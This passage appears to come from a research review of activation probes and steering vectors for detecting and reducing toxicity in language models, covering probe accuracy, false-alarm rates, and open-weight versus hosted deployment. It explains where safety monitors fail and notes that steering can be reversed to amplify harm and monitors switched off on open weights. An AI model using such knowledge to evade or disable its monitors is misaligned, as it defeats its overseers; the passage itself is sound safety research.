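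How well such monitors work depends on what they are compared with. In preliminary tests for *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), activation probes detected harmful prompts better than three models that are now old, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini, when those models were asked to judge the same prompts. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 83% and 84% on two harmful-content benchmarks with probes on Llama-3.1-8B. It concludes that safety information is linearly separable in the hidden states, but its probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on the model's final layer would have about 4,100. The results therefore show that the hidden states contain safety information, but not that a linear probe can read it.

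In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), a linear probe on the text vectors of NV-Embed, a large embedding model, beat a smaller fine-tuned classifier by about 3 points on ToxiGen, matched it on a second dataset, and lost to it on the other two. *HatePrototypes* (2025) averages the hidden representations of as few as 50 labeled examples per class and assigns a new text to the class whose average it most resembles. This method can often classify a text at an early layer, without running the rest of the network. Both studies used models built or fine-tuned for classifying text, so neither shows how much of the signal a detoxified chatbot retains.

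*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested whether probes add anything to the words themselves, using XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. The probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a set written by other people, the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier's to 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On distilled versions of the models, which had gone through further training, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts. A developer who detoxifies a model and keeps the old monitor should expect a similar risk of more false alarms.

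Detoxification makes false alarms matter more, even if the probe is unaffected. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| Toxic replies per 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

As detoxification improves, toxic replies become rarer and a larger share of alarms are false. An automatic block would mostly stop harmless replies, so the score is more useful for choosing which replies get a second, more resource-intensive check. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues more generally that a high AUC on stored examples does not show that an alarm works. It cites a monitor with an AUC of 0.94 whose interventions could make an agent less successful at its task.

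An ordinary text classifier is a strong alternative to a probe. It can detect toxicity in the finished reply, and it keeps working when the developer replaces the model. A probe is useful mainly when compute is limited or when the system must act before the user sees the text.

### When a readable direction does not steer

A direction that works very well for monitoring can still be poor for steering. Suppose the activations for toxic and harmless texts differ on average by (2, 1), and the within-group variance is 4 for the first coordinate and 0.25 for the second. The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 4), so it puts most of its weight on the second coordinate. Its cosine similarity with the mean difference is 0.55. If the model's output depends mainly on the first coordinate, steering along the probe's direction will have little effect on it.

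Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three post-trained models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They constructed a series of directions running from the one that adjusts for variance to the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \;\propto\; (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within the two groups, $I$ the identity matrix and $\lambda$ a number that moves the direction towards $\Delta\mu$ as it grows. The study compared all directions with their side effects on neutral text held equal. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was never the best steering direction. The best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, while the sentiment probe steered about as well as the mean difference. The study did not cover toxicity, but its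 results are a good reason for developers to fit separate directions for monitoring and steering.

Some properties can be decoded but not steered. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that steering along hallucination probes failed to correct the answers in all seven models tested. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Steering with the mean difference works when that direction lines up with the vectors that turn hidden states into words. Toxicity should therefore be fairly easy to steer, because toxicity directions often project onto swear words. Veiled contempt may be harder to steer because it uses ordinary vocabulary.

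The models in these studies also differ from detoxified models. DAPI and DeStein started from the original GPT-2 Large, and the OLMo experiment applied either steering or DPO to each model, but never both. CausalDetox and Herbster and colleagues came closer by using models that instruction tuning had already made less toxic, but they fitted new directions to those models, so their results don't show whether an old direction still works after training. The best evidence on that question concerns honesty. Herbster's team fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering with the honesty direction from the original model cut the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

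None of this shows how well steering works on models such as the DPO-trained Llama and Aya, whose toxicity signal had weakened. One could test this directly by fitting directions to the same model before and after DPO and comparing how much toxicity each removes at an equal loss in general performance.

### Open weights and hosted models

Reversing one sign turns the defence into an attack. Anyone who can subtract $\alpha\hat v$ from the hidden states can also add it, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify harmful behaviour. How much this matters depends on who controls the running model:

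| | Open weights | Hosted behind an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the hidden states | Anyone | The provider |
| Who can steer towards toxicity | Anyone | The provider |
| Who can switch off a monitor | Anyone | The provider |
| What a malicious user can still try | Steering, fine-tuning and prompts | Prompts, and fine-tuning where the provider offers it |

There is a fairly strong case for keeping the signal in a hosted model. Users benefit from steering and monitoring but cannot use either against the provider. The abusive system prompts in the Llama and Qwen tests resemble a real situation in which a business customer writes the instructions but the provider controls the computation.

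When a model's weights are open, a monitor protects only those who choose to run it. An attacker can also exploit the retained signal with little effort, because finding a mean difference takes a few hundred labelled texts and no training. But even if the signal were erased, an attacker could still fine-tune the model on a small set of toxic examples, which restored some toxicity even after REPO, or download a base model that nobody has detoxified. For insults and slurs, keeping the direction therefore probably adds little harm, while erasing it would take a useful tool away from honest developers who build on the model.

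Fine-tuning services fall between the two cases. The customer changes the weights, but the provider still runs the model and can keep a probe on it. The provider would need to test the probe on the customer's fine-tuned model and set a new threshold before relying on it.
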